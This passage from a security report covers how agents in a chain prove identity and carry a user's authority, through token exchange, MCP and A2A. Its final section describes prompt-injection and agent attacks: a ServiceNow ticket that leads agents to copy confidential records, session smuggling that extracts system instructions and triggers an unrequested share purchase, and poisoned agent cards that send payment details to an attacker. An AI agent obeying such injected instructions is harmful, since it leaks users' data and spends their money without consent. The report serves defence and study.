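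SPIRE's design supports Kasselman and colleagues on speed. The helper obtains certificates before any program asks for them, so a new copy of B can get one from a cache on its own machine. Prakash's discussion of SPIFFE gives no figure for the delay. The delay probably matters mostly when a sub-agent needs an identity that nobody has registered yet. His point about infrastructure is stronger, at least for a small company that would have to set up and run SPIRE just for a few agents.

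The cache is fast because the identity belongs to a kind of program, so every copy can share it. If the company starts a new copy of B for each invoice, a hundred copies may be running at once under the same identifier, and C cannot use it to distinguish the copy working for Maya. The company could register each copy separately, but that would bring back the delay. Or it could leave the certificate unchanged and put the details of each task in a token.

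With Prakash's method, each copy has its own key from the start. But C cannot tell from a new public key what kind of program holds it, because no outside party has inspected the process. C has to rely on the statement from the agent that started the process, and a prompt injection may have misled that agent too.

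## Token exchange: keeping the user's identity through a chain, from 2020

B's certificate proves to C that B is calling, but C also needs confirmation that the call is for Maya before it can apply her $5,000 limit. B could send an existing token, either Maya's or its own, but each would hide one of the two identities from C.

### What goes wrong with Maya's token, or with B's

When Maya logs in, the authorisation server issues an access token to her assistant, A. A could copy it to B, and B to C. Keycloak's *Configuring and using token exchange*, part of the manual for a widely used authorisation server, lists four drawbacks of handing over a user's own token. The token is not restricted to the service the agent needs, so the agent can use it with any other service that accepts it. It grants all the user's permissions, which for Maya might include reading her email. The receiving service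 cannot distinguish the user's requests from the agent's. Nobody has asked the user whether this agent may act for her.

The tianpan.co blog post *The OAuth Scope Your Agent Inherited When On-Behalf-Of Quietly Became Act-As* (2026) describes a security team that approved an agent that acts "on behalf of" a user. The logs name only the user, so after an incident the investigation starts as a review of the employee's conduct. After a $4,800 fraud, Maya would have to explain a payment she never asked for.

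B could instead request a token for itself. When Auth0, which sells login services, issues an agent a token this way, the agent is the subject and no user is involved. C then has no user to look up and can only apply B's permissions, which have to be broad enough for everyone B works for. The $9,000 request would pass if B also serves people who are allowed to approve that much. DataRobot's *Delegation chains, the confused deputy, and the protocols you actually deploy* identifies this shortcut as the way agent systems create confused deputies.

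### How B exchanges one token for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, standardised a way for a program to trade a token it has received for one suited to its next call. Box, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce already used the pattern in production, according to a co-author's blog (self-issued.info). Keycloak offered token exchange only as a preview until version 26.2 (Graziano, *Standard Token Exchange is now officially supported in Keycloak 26.2*, 2025).

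Suppose A has already made one exchange and called B with the resulting token. To call C, B sends the authorisation server this request, shown here without its web encoding:

```
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      = (the token B received from A)
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token        = (B's own token)
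actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
audience           = payment-agent-C
scope              = payments:create
```

The subject token identifies the person B is working for, and the actor token identifies B. The audience is the service where B wants to use the new token, and the scope lists the permissions it wants there. The server handles the request in four steps:

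1. It authenticates B, for example by B's mutual TLS certificate. The standard lets a deployer skip this step, but warns that anyone holding a stolen token could then trade it for others.
2. It validates both tokens.
3. It decides, under its own policy, whether B may act for Maya and with which permissions.
4. It signs a new token and returns it to B. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.

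The server should also check who the subject token was meant for. Keycloak rejects an exchange if the requesting program is not in the subject token's audience, unless the program is exchanging a token issued to itself. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) reports that deployers' most common mistake is to check the subject token against the name of the service that the agent wants to call next. A obtained the subject token to call B, so its audience should be B, and only the new token should name C.

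All this assumes that A, B and C trust the same authorisation server. A later section covers transaction tokens and cross-domain chaining, which deal with chains that cross between organisations.

### Impersonation and delegation

An impersonation token names only Maya, so to C she appears to be calling directly. This is still safer than forwarding her login token, because the server can restrict the new token to a single service, a few permissions or one use. A delegation token names both Maya and B, with B in the act claim, the field for the party acting for the token's subject.

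Jones and colleagues note that a request without an actor token can only produce impersonation. Including one makes delegation possible, but whether the new token names both parties depends on the server's policy. authentik's *Token exchange*, the manual for another authorisation server, says that the server issues an impersonation token if the actor token is missing and, since version 2026.8, a delegation token if it is present. Because the actor token is optional, a programmer who leaves it out gets no error message and a working token that does not identify the agent.

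A related claim, may_act, records in advance who may become the actor. When Maya logs in, the server can put a may_act claim naming A in her token, then check that A matches the claim when A asks for an exchange. The standard describes this as one possible use but doesn't require it.

Keycloak's version of delegation, a preview feature that is off by default, requires a may_act claim. An administrator first gives A permission to act for Maya, who approves this on a consent screen at each login. During the exchange, Keycloak checks that the actor token belongs to the party named in may_act. It then issues a new token with an act claim but no may_act claim. These rules appear to limit Keycloak to one delegated exchange, because B would present a token without may_act and Keycloak would refuse it. Auth0 allows up to five hops.

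### Maya's token after one exchange and after two

On a server that allows longer chains, A exchanges Maya's login token for one it can use to call B:

```
{
  "iss": "company-auth",
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "agent-B",
  "exp": 1796475600,
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:create",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
}
```

B then exchanges that token for one it can use to call C:

```
{
  "iss": "company-auth",
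  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "payment-agent-C",
  "exp": 1796475600,
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-B",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
  }
}
```

Maya remains the subject throughout. The outer act claim identifies the current actor, and the previous actor moves inside it. Once C has verified the server's signature, it can draw these conclusions:

| Field | What C may conclude |
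|---|---|
| iss | The company's authorisation server issued the token |
| sub | The server accepted Maya as the person B is acting for |
| aud | The token is for use at C and nowhere else |
| exp | The token is no longer valid after 13:00 |
| scope | B may create payments, with no payee or amount specified |
| outer act | The server accepted B as the party now acting for Maya |
| inner act | The server recorded A as an earlier actor |

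C should check that the outer actor is also the program at the other end of the connection. B's certificate contains spiffe://company.example/accounts/agent-b, while the token contains agent-B. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), a draft that aims to make act claims consistent between systems, does not allow C to treat two identifiers as the same party just because they look similar. C's operators have to configure which certificate name corresponds to which actor.

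They also have to know how their vendor fills in these fields. In Auth0's tokens, the inner act claim identifies the application that started the process, such as the browser app where the user logged in. Microsoft documents its own claims for agent tokens, including xms_act_fct.

### Why B cannot pass A's token straight to C

The token that A sent to B has B as its audience, so C must reject it. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707; Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) gave programs a standard way to request a token restricted to a particular service. The program puts the service's address in a parameter named "resource", and the server issuing the token limits it to that service. An attacker who takes over C then can't use the tokens C has received from B to access the company's email server.

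A token with several audiences loses this protection. Suppose B asked for one token that works at both C and the company's document archive, with permission to create payments and read documents. The server would treat this as a request for both permissions at both services, and C could use the token to read Maya's documents. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage programs to name a single resource per request.

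Keycloak does not yet support the resource parameter in token exchange. authentik rejects any exchange request that contains it, so that no program wrongly assumes the token is restricted to that resource. Both accept the audience parameter instead. The receiving service has to enforce the restriction, whichever parameter the program uses. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) requires each service to check, on every request, that the token was meant for that service and that action.

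### The $9,000 and $4,800 requests

C can now look up Maya's approval limit. It pays the $420 and refuses the $9,000, although its own limit is $50,000. The token does not contain her limit, so this works only if C consults the company's approval rules. If C checked only the signature, audience and scope, it would accept the $9,000 request because the token is valid.

The $4,800 request still passes because it is within Maya's limit. The hidden text changed the payment order but not the token.

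A more specific token would not solve this. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention a request field called authorization_details, which can describe permitted actions in more detail than a scope can. But B asks for its token after its model has read the invoice, so it could ask for a token to pay $4,800 to the attacker's account. The exchange gives the server no record of Maya's request to compare this with.

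### Does the nested claim prove the chain?

The server writes and signs the list of actors in nested act claims. Its signature prevents anyone else from altering the list unnoticed, but A signs no part of it. If the server is mistaken about A, or an attacker controls the server, C receives a false history with a valid signature. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* describes nested act claims as a "complete, cryptographically bound delegation trail", while McGuinness describes them as history within the issuer's trust model, without independent cryptographic evidence for each earlier hop.

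Under the standard, C may base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". A rule such as "pay only if A is in the chain" therefore breaks the standard.

Such a rule would also be unreliable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending or validating the path across exchanges. One server might keep A's entry while another drops it, so A's absence from a token does not show that A took no part. A's presence doesn't prove much either, because the server has to validate the subject token and the actor token, but the standard doesn't require it to establish that both belong to the same task. Chain splicing, which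 the section on forged delegation chains explains, exploits this gap.

A company that distrusts A can still block it at the authorisation server, which can refuse A's exchange request because A would become the current actor. After a fraud, investigators can also use the history to identify the agents whose inputs they should examine.

### Settings that the standard leaves open

Authlete, which makes authorisation software, warns in *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the specification does not define details needed for a secure exchange. One of the most important of these is whether permissions shrink along the chain. B may request any scope, and the server's policy determines what B gets. By default, Keycloak lets a program request scopes and audiences that the original token lacked.

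A practical reason for this is that Maya's assistant, A, may not need to create payments itself, and it is safer if A never holds that permission. The manual therefore lists insufficient permissions among the ordinary reasons for an exchange. But authority can then grow along the chain. B could exchange a token from A that only allows reading invoices for one that allows payments, if B's own configuration includes that scope. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* criticises token exchange because a program may receive permissions that an intermediary in the chain never had. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, likewise distinguishes recording a delegation chain from narrowing the authority that passes along it.

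Keycloak's administrators can turn on a policy that permits only narrowing. Macaroons don't need this setting, because B cannot remove a caveat however the server is configured. South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that exchange through a server centralises policy and simplifies revocation, but each exchange adds delay.

C's developers also have to decide whether to read the act claim. McGuinness recommends, but does not require, checking whether this actor may act for this user. According to tianpan.co, most production services in 2026 do not read the claim, though the post gives no data. If C ignores it, a delegation token has the same effect as an impersonation token. If C reads it, the company can set a lower limit for when B acts for Maya, say $1,000 unless she confirms the payment herself. This would stop the $4,800 payment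 but not a fraudulent one for $900.

Revocation is harder because the standard creates no lasting link between the token that goes into an exchange and the one that comes out. Whether revoking the first token also revokes the second depends on the implementation. If Maya notices something odd at 12:40 and the company revokes the token that A used to call B, C can keep accepting B's newer token until 13:00.

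In Keycloak, revoking the first access token leaves the one exchanged for it valid. According to the manual, tracking such chains would add considerable overhead, and administrators should keep access tokens short-lived. Keycloak does try to revoke the whole chain if the exchange produced a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. Airlock's exchange server does not support revocation, according to the company's *Token Exchange service overview*.

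South calls revocation "largely unsolved" and suggests capping the number of operations a credential allows, to limit the damage if it is revoked late. A token valid for one payment would stop B from making a second payment before 13:00, if C keeps track of used tokens.

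## What the agent protocols MCP and A2A check, 2024 to 2026

Agents also need an agreed format for requests to tools and other agents, and two open protocols now dominate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. In Maya's company, A would call B and B would call C over A2A. C would then use MCP to call the payment service that connects to the bank.

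In MCP, the agent's software is the client and the program that offers tools is the server. The client fetches each tool's name, description and parameters, and the agent's model chooses which tools to call. The payment service might offer one tool, create_payment, that takes a payee and an amount. MCP's main software libraries had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol release announcement.

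### MCP's rules up to 2025

The first Model Context Protocol specification, from November 2024, left authentication and authorisation out of its core, but clients and servers could agree on their own methods. A March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth 2.1.

According to Parecki (2025), a co-author of the OAuth 2.1 draft, the next revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from June 2025, moved token issuing and user login from MCP servers to a separate authorisation server. A company can use the authorisation server it already has. The revision also made clients use the "resource" parameter from RFC 8707 to request a token for one particular server.

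An OAuth client also needs a client ID, which identifies it to the authorisation server. Developers traditionally register for one in advance, but an agent may connect to a server its developer didn't know about. MCP's early solution was dynamic client registration, in which the software registers itself and receives a new ID. For clients and servers with no earlier relationship, the November 2025 MCP specification instead recommends a client ID metadata document. The client ID is then the web address of this document, which gives the authorisation server the client's name and the addresses where it may send users after login.

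### The revision of 28 July 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how an agent gets access under the current rules. If A connected to the payment service directly, the steps would be:

1. A calls the service without a token. The service refuses and tells A where to find a document naming its authorisation server.
2. A makes up a secret and opens a browser page at the authorisation server, where Maya logs in and approves the access. A's request names the payment service as the resource.
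3. The authorisation server sends Maya's browser back to A's redirect address with an authorisation code.
4. A trades the code and the secret for an access token. Someone who intercepted only the code could not do this.
5. A sends the token with every call, and the service must check that the token names it as the audience.

C runs on a server and has no browser in which Maya could log in. The rules allow C to log in as itself, but the payment service could then identify only C. To apply Maya's limit, the service would need an exchanged token with Maya as its subject.

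Authorisation is optional in MCP, so an operator can run a server without it. MCP's tokens are bearer tokens, and only the audience check limits what a thief can do with one. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) therefore rates MCP's protection against stolen tokens as partial.

One of the July changes addresses a mix-up attack. An MCP deployment can span several servers and organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*), so one client may deal with many authorisation servers. An attacker who runs one of them tries to make the client confuse it with an honest one. If this works, Maya logs in at the honest server, but the client sends her authorisation code to the attacker.

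To prevent this, the client now records which authorisation server it is using before it opens the browser. The response should name the server that produced it, and the client must check that the two names match exactly before it sends the authorisation code anywhere. If the response doesn't name a server and the server never announced that it would include its name, the client may still proceed. The maintainers expect a later version to close this gap, according to their post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026).

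The revision also removed sessions, so each request is now self-contained. A client should state its name in every request, but it chooses that name itself, so the name doesn't verify who is calling. Each request must also repeat the tool's name in a header, which lets a gateway allow or refuse the call without reading its body. A gateway that checks only this header cannot distinguish a call for $420 from one for $4,800. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), developers can now have a tool's parameters copied into headers too.

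Permissions can grow while an agent works. Suppose A's token only allows reading invoices, and A calls create_payment. The service rejects the call and lists the permission it requires. A then requests a new token that covers this permission and all those it requested before. The authorisation server can refuse or prompt Maya for approval first, but if it issues the token, A gains broader permissions, whereas attenuation only allows permissions to be narrowed.

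Since June 2025, an MCP server has also been able to ask the user a question during a call. Under the July rules, the payment service can respond to a payment request with "Pay $4,800 to this account?", and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. This could stop the payment, but the answer reaches the service as ordinary data from C, so the service has to trust that C asked Maya.

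### Token passthrough

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it unchanged. Suppose the bank issues Maya a token for its interface, and C sends this token to the payment service, which passes it to the bank. The payment goes through, and the developer doesn't have to obtain a second token.

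C now holds a token that works at the bank directly, so it can bypass the payment service and any limit enforced there. The bank's records may show the request as coming from someone other than the payment service that sent it, which makes fraud harder to investigate. If the payment service doesn't check tokens at all, a thief with a stolen bank token can also use the service to relay requests to the bank.

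MCP's authorisation rules forbid servers to accept or pass on tokens that were not issued for them. The payment service therefore needs a separate token for the bank. It could get one through token exchange if the bank's authorisation server supports it.

### The proxy that reuses Maya's consent

The guidance also describes a web version of Hardy's confused deputy. Suppose the payment service is a proxy that connects many MCP clients to the bank. An attack becomes possible when four conditions hold together:

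- The proxy uses a single client ID at the bank, whichever client is calling.
- Any client can register with the proxy dynamically.
- After a user first approves the proxy, the bank's authorisation server stores a cookie in the user's browser and doesn't ask again.
- The proxy does not ask users to approve each new client.

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Maya connects A to the bank through the proxy and approves the access on the bank's consent screen.
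2. The bank's authorisation server sets a cookie recording her consent for the proxy's client ID.
3. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives a redirect address on the attacker's own server, and sends Maya a link that starts a login for this client.
4. Maya clicks the link. The proxy sends her browser to the bank under its usual client ID, and the browser still has the cookie.
5. The bank's authorisation server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
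6. The browser returns to the proxy, which issues an authorisation code for the attacker's client and sends it to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker trades the code for an access token to the proxy.
8. The attacker calls the proxy's tools, and the proxy uses Maya's access at the bank.

The attacker does not need Maya's password or any of her keys. The bank checked whether she had approved the proxy, and she had. The secret that protects authorisation codes from interception does not help either, because the attacker started this login and created the secret.

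To prevent this, the proxy must get Maya's consent for each client separately before it sends her to the bank. It must keep a record of the clients each user has approved. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the code. The proxy must also refuse any redirect address that doesn't exactly match the registered one.

To tie a login to one browser, the proxy stores a random value that works only once and expires after a short time, such as ten minutes. The proxy must not set this value in a cookie until Maya has approved the client, or an attacker could use a crafted link to skip the consent page.

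The July revision deprecated dynamic registration, but the attack still works against proxies that support it. Client ID metadata documents probably don't remove the need for separate consent, since an attacker can publish one too. But they let the consent page show a web address, which Maya may notice is unfamiliar if she reads it.

### How many MCP servers check their callers?

In 2025, the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers through Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools to an anonymous caller. This finding is often repeated, including by Prakash, as a claim that about 2,000 servers all lacked authentication. TrendAI's *MCP Security* reports another early scan, which found 492 servers with no client authentication or encryption.

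The newest count is in *MCP Servers on the Internet* by Censys, which scans the public internet. Censys began collecting data on MCP on 24 April 2026. By 28 April it had found 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses, and by 6 May more than 21,000. Some of the increase probably came from scanners finding servers that already existed.

Censys requested a list of each service's tools and data sources but ran none of the tools. Of the 12,520 services, 11,379 listed at least one tool. Based on the tools' names, Censys classed 687 as giving control over the underlying system, for example by running commands, and nine as processing payments. Some exposed servers may be decoys. The count may also omit servers that immediately reject anonymous callers, so it can't show what share of all MCP servers lacks authentication.

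An MCP server may list its tools openly and still refuse to run them for anonymous callers. In *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, the cloud security company Wiz tested whether exposed servers would do either for such callers. About 70% returned their full list of tools, and about 42% returned real data when the researchers called a tool. Wiz does not say how many servers it tested, and its researchers avoided tools that might change or delete records.

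Many of these servers store a login for the system behind them and use it for any caller. One returned a named person's retirement account balance without requiring the caller to log in. This is ambient authority again, available to anyone on the internet. The system behind the server receives a normal request with the usual credentials, so the call triggers no alert.

Wiz's scan found nearly all servers using the original 2024 version of the protocol, while Censys's found 89.4% using the March 2025 version. Client and server negotiated the version when they connected, so the difference may come from what each probe proposed. A newer version number would not show that a server authenticates callers.

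### Agent cards in A2A

Before B can call C over A2A, it needs C's agent card. The A2A specification defines the card as a JSON document describing an agent's identity, capabilities, skills, address and authentication requirements. C publishes it at a standard path on its web server. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the name, version and skills among the required fields, but security schemes and signatures as optional.

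A2A messages themselves don't identify the caller. The early A2A specification treats agents as standard enterprise applications and handles identity in the web connection underneath. The card tells callers what to present there, such as an API key, an OAuth token or a client certificate for mutual TLS. Adapted from an example in the documentation of Certified, a tool for mutual TLS, part of C's card might read:

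```
{
  "name": "payment-agent-C",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supported_interfaces": [
    { "protocol_binding": "jsonrpc",
      "url": "https://agent-c.company.example" }
  ],
  "security_schemes": {
    "mtls": { "type": "mutualTLS" }
  },
  "security_requirements": [{ "mtls": [] }]
}
```

This tells B to present a certificate, but C's software still has to enforce the requirement.

B also relies on the card for C's address. The documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, warns that anyone who can alter or replace a card can redirect calls to a different host or remove an authentication requirement. Signing the card guards against this. The signer first puts the card's JSON into a canonical form, with fields in a fixed order and standard spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature identifies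 the key used to make it and gives the address of a key set where the client can find that key.

B should not trust every key set a card points to, because a forger could sign a false card and point to their own keys. If B already has reason to trust the key, a valid signature proves that the key's holder signed exactly this card. The proof still holds after B has stored the card or received it through a directory, whereas TLS protects only the connection that delivered it.

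The signature does not prove that the card is true. Prakash describes the identities in agent cards as self-declared and unattested, and a false description still verifies if the right key signed it. A signed card can also contain a prompt injection (card poisoning), and so can later messages from an authenticated agent (session smuggling). The next section covers both attacks. C's card also doesn't help C decide about a payment, because it contains nothing about B or Maya.

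### Passing Maya's authority to the next agent

Neither protocol by itself passes Maya's authority from one agent to the next. Dantuluri and Sundi find that MCP's July 2026 rules do not narrow authority at each hop or record delegation between agents. In A2A, B can present an exchanged token that names Maya as the subject if C accepts OAuth tokens, but the company has to arrange this outside the protocol.

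A2A 1.0 lets an agent stop mid-task and ask for authorisation. AGNTCY, a project that builds infrastructure for agents, explains in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that the request travels along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. C could pause before paying the $4,800, B would then pause, and A would ask Maya. She would presumably refuse if she saw the amount and the account. But the question reaches her through B, whose model has already read the hidden text, and B might describe the payment only as "invoice 881".

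The A2A specification deliberately leaves open what Maya's approval covers, how long it lasts and how it can be revoked. If she approves, one company's software could apply her approval to a single payment, and another's to every payment B requests that afternoon. She can have A ask B to cancel the task, but A2A does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed, and C may already have paid by then.

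## Attacks that passed through authenticated agents, 2025 and 2026

The hidden text in Maya's invoice is an invented example, but researchers carried out similar attacks in 2025 and 2026 on a commercial product and on test systems, some of which were built with A2A. In most of these attacks, every agent was the program it appeared to be. Four of the accounts come from three companies that sell security products, which gives them a commercial reason to stress the danger. These accounts show that an attack can work, but not how often it would.

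### The ServiceNow ticket

ServiceNow sells help desk software, and its Now Assist product adds agents that can read support tickets and act on them. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for such software, described how an ordinary employee could misuse these agents. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, had discovered the method earlier that year.

Now Assist agents can call on each other even if nobody has linked them in a workflow. When one agent can't finish a task alone, the orchestrator looks for another that can help. The agents must be on the same team and set to "discoverable", and their model must support the feature. All of this is on by default. The software also puts agents on the same team automatically when an administrator deploys them to the same chat channel, often without the administrator realising.

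Costello deployed two agents that came with the product to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories. The other could read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets. He then created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. The attack had five steps:

1. The low-privileged user filed a ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the text of a second, confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it could not do so itself.
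2. The administrator had the first agent process the new ticket.
3. The agent's model took the description as an instruction, and the platform brought in the second agent.
4. The second agent read the confidential ticket and copied its text into the attacker's ticket.
5. The low-privileged user opened their own ticket and read the confidential text.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

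The agents ran with the rights of the administrator, who had started the interaction. The ticket's author had far fewer rights, but the platform ignored them. An administrator may read the confidential ticket and edit the attacker's, so re-checking the original user's rights at every hop would have approved both actions. Maya's $4,800 payment passes this check for the same reason.

Applying the rights of whoever wrote the instruction would have blocked the copying. But the model received the administrator's request and the ticket as one stream of text, so the platform had no simple way to tell which one had led to an action.

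ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk. The Hacker News quotes Costello as also describing "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow's position is defensible on access control, since no agent exceeded the administrator's rights, but the defaults are harder to defend because they let an agent that reads text from any employee call on one that can change records.

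AppOmni recommends putting such agents in separate teams and having a person approve each action by a powerful tool. Separate teams would limit what the injection could achieve, but would not prevent it. Approval would help only if the administrator read each request carefully.

### How often does such a leak succeed?

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on a test system, which gives some idea of the frequency of such attacks. In this system, the user talks to an orchestrator agent, which can call one agent that queries a staff database and another that sends emails. The database has a public table and a private table containing social security numbers. The database agent can see the private table only when working for a user with the necessary privilege.

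The attacker isn't authorised to read the private numbers, so they hide instructions in a text field of the public table. A privileged user later asks something harmless, such as which department a colleague works in. Even with the access control working correctly, a successful attack makes the database agent follow the hidden instructions, fetch the private numbers and get the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker.

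Naik and colleagues ran each of five models 3,000 times, using ten attacks in two versions. In the harder version, the attacker did not know how the database was organised. The average number of user queries per successful theft in that version was:

| Model used for all agents | Queries per successful theft, across three database sizes |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 to 20 |
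| GPT-4.1 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | no theft |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no theft |

These rates come from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Even the good results depended on the test setup. Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the numbers out, but in a variant without the email agent it sometimes copied them into the public table, where the attacker could read them.

A strong model also gave little protection when it worked with a weaker one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini running the agents below it, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the injected instruction before passing it on, so the message that reached Claude Sonnet 4 was not obviously suspicious. Signing the messages between agents would not have helped, because the database agent wrote the reworded message itself.

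### Impersonating an administrator

Costello's other ServiceNow finding, BodySnatcher, was an authentication failure. An attacker with no account could impersonate any user of a customer's ServiceNow system, knowing only that person's email address. AppOmni reported it to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025.

The flaw was in connections that ServiceNow had added to let outside agents reach its own agents. A caller had to present a secret, but the secret was the same for every customer and never changed. The caller then supplied an email address, and the system treated the caller as the owner of that address without asking for a password or a second proof of identity.

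According to AppOmni, this impersonation would have been of little use by itself, since the system sent its replies to an address the attacker did not control. The agents made it much more serious. Posing as an administrator, Costello had the record-management agent create a new account and give it the administrator role. The agent asked for confirmation before each step. Costello could not see its questions, but he could guess when it would ask and send another message telling it to proceed. Confirmation gave no protection because the system accepted the answers from the same impostor over the same channel.

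ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. It fixed the problem within a week by changing the secrets and removing the powerful agent. Willing (2026) reports in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* that, in January 2026, the company said it knew of no one who had used the flaw to attack customers. Willing attributes the attack to familiar problems such as shared secrets and notes that it needed no clever prompt injection.

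The methods in the earlier sections deal with this case well. If each customer's connection had its own private key, an outsider could not have opened one. A signed token from the customer's login server could have replaced the bare email address. Neither would have helped against the ticket attack, in which the administrator and both agents were genuine.

### Session smuggling over A2A

The agent that receives a call can also be the attacker. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A2A lets two agents converse over several turns, so a malicious agent can send the calling agent its own instructions before it returns the answer.

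Unit 42 built a financial assistant that could see a user's investments and buy shares. It used A2A to call a remote research assistant that Unit 42 had made malicious. When the user asked for a briefing on AI market news, the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant.

In the first demonstration, the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually disclosing the user's earlier conversation, its own system instructions and the details of its tools. In the second, the research assistant sent extra instructions, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. Both times the user got the expected news summary. The developers' interface showed the exchanges between the agents, but an ordinary chat window probably would not have.

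Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the technique outside its tests. It recommends signed agent cards but concedes that they don't help once someone has subverted a trusted agent. It considers asking the user to confirm the most effective defence, provided the request reaches them through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. BodySnatcher shows why the channel matters. Unit 42 also suggests recording the purpose of the original request and ending the conversation if the other agent strays from it, which is similar to an intent capsule.

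In Unit 42's view, session smuggling does not reveal a flaw in A2A, since the same thing could happen in any protocol that lets agents remember a conversation. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the protocol itself and is more critical. It turns the text of A2A 1.0 into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, and assumes that everyone has turned on the optional protections, including card signing. A search of the model found eleven attacks that an authenticated party could carry out while following every rule.

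One of these attacks lets a client add a task to another client's conversation, because the specification doesn't require the server to tie a conversation to the client that started it. With mutual TLS, the server could prevent this by recording which certificate opened each conversation and rejecting requests made with a different one.

Mutual TLS helps less against another of the attacks, which occurs in chains of agents. A2A does not carry the original user's identity from hop to hop, so a malicious agent in the middle can collect credentials that others send through it, and the agents further along cannot check whom it is working for. Lotfi and colleagues reported both problems to the A2A maintainers and are working with them on changes to the specification.

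### Poisoned agent cards

A malicious agent may not even have to wait for a call. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, from March 2026, describes an attack through the card that an agent publishes about itself. In this test, a host agent arranges hotel bookings by passing them to remote agents over A2A:

1. The host agent collects the cards of all the remote agents it knows and stores them. The attacker has put instructions in the description on one of these cards.
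2. A user asks for a hotel room and gives their name, travel dates and payment card details.
3. The host agent gives its model the request, all the stored cards and a list of available tools, and asks it for a plan.
4. The model treats the text on the attacker's card as part of its instructions. Its plan starts by sending the whole booking, including the payment details, to the attacker's web address.
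5. The host agent carries out the plan, then passes the booking to the hotel agent as usual.

Keysight does not name the model or give a success rate, and the article promotes a product that simulates this attack. The host agent in the test was unusually exposed, with tools for sending data to any web address and running code. If the attacker's agent won the booking, it might receive the payment details anyway. The attack is probably more dangerous when the host agent chooses another agent, because the model reads every stored agent card before it chooses.

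Such cards appear to be rare so far. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained a claim that its publisher's agent should be the top recommendation for anyone seeking cryptocurrency agents, which is much less serious than stealing payment details. The survey could not cover cards that companies use only on their internal networks.

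A signed card can still contain harmful instructions, so Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested a filter in which a separate model, with no tools or memory, reads each card before the host agent does. The filter's usefulness depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 5% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 46% of the harmless ones.

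### Do models obey agents where they refuse people?

These attacks may have succeeded because models trust other agents more than they trust people. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested this on 18 models available in mid-2025 (*The Dark Side of LLMs*, 2025). They tried three ways of getting each model to install malicious software on a computer, and counted a model as vulnerable if it did so at least once in up to 18 attempts.

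| Source of the instruction | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| A user | 17 of 18 |
| Hidden text in a document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent that had read the document | 18 of 18 |

The last result is less alarming than it sounds because only one model, Llama 4, refused the user and then obeyed the agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the hidden text and obeyed the agent, but they had also obeyed the user. A count of models that failed at least once is also weak evidence of how often each one fails.

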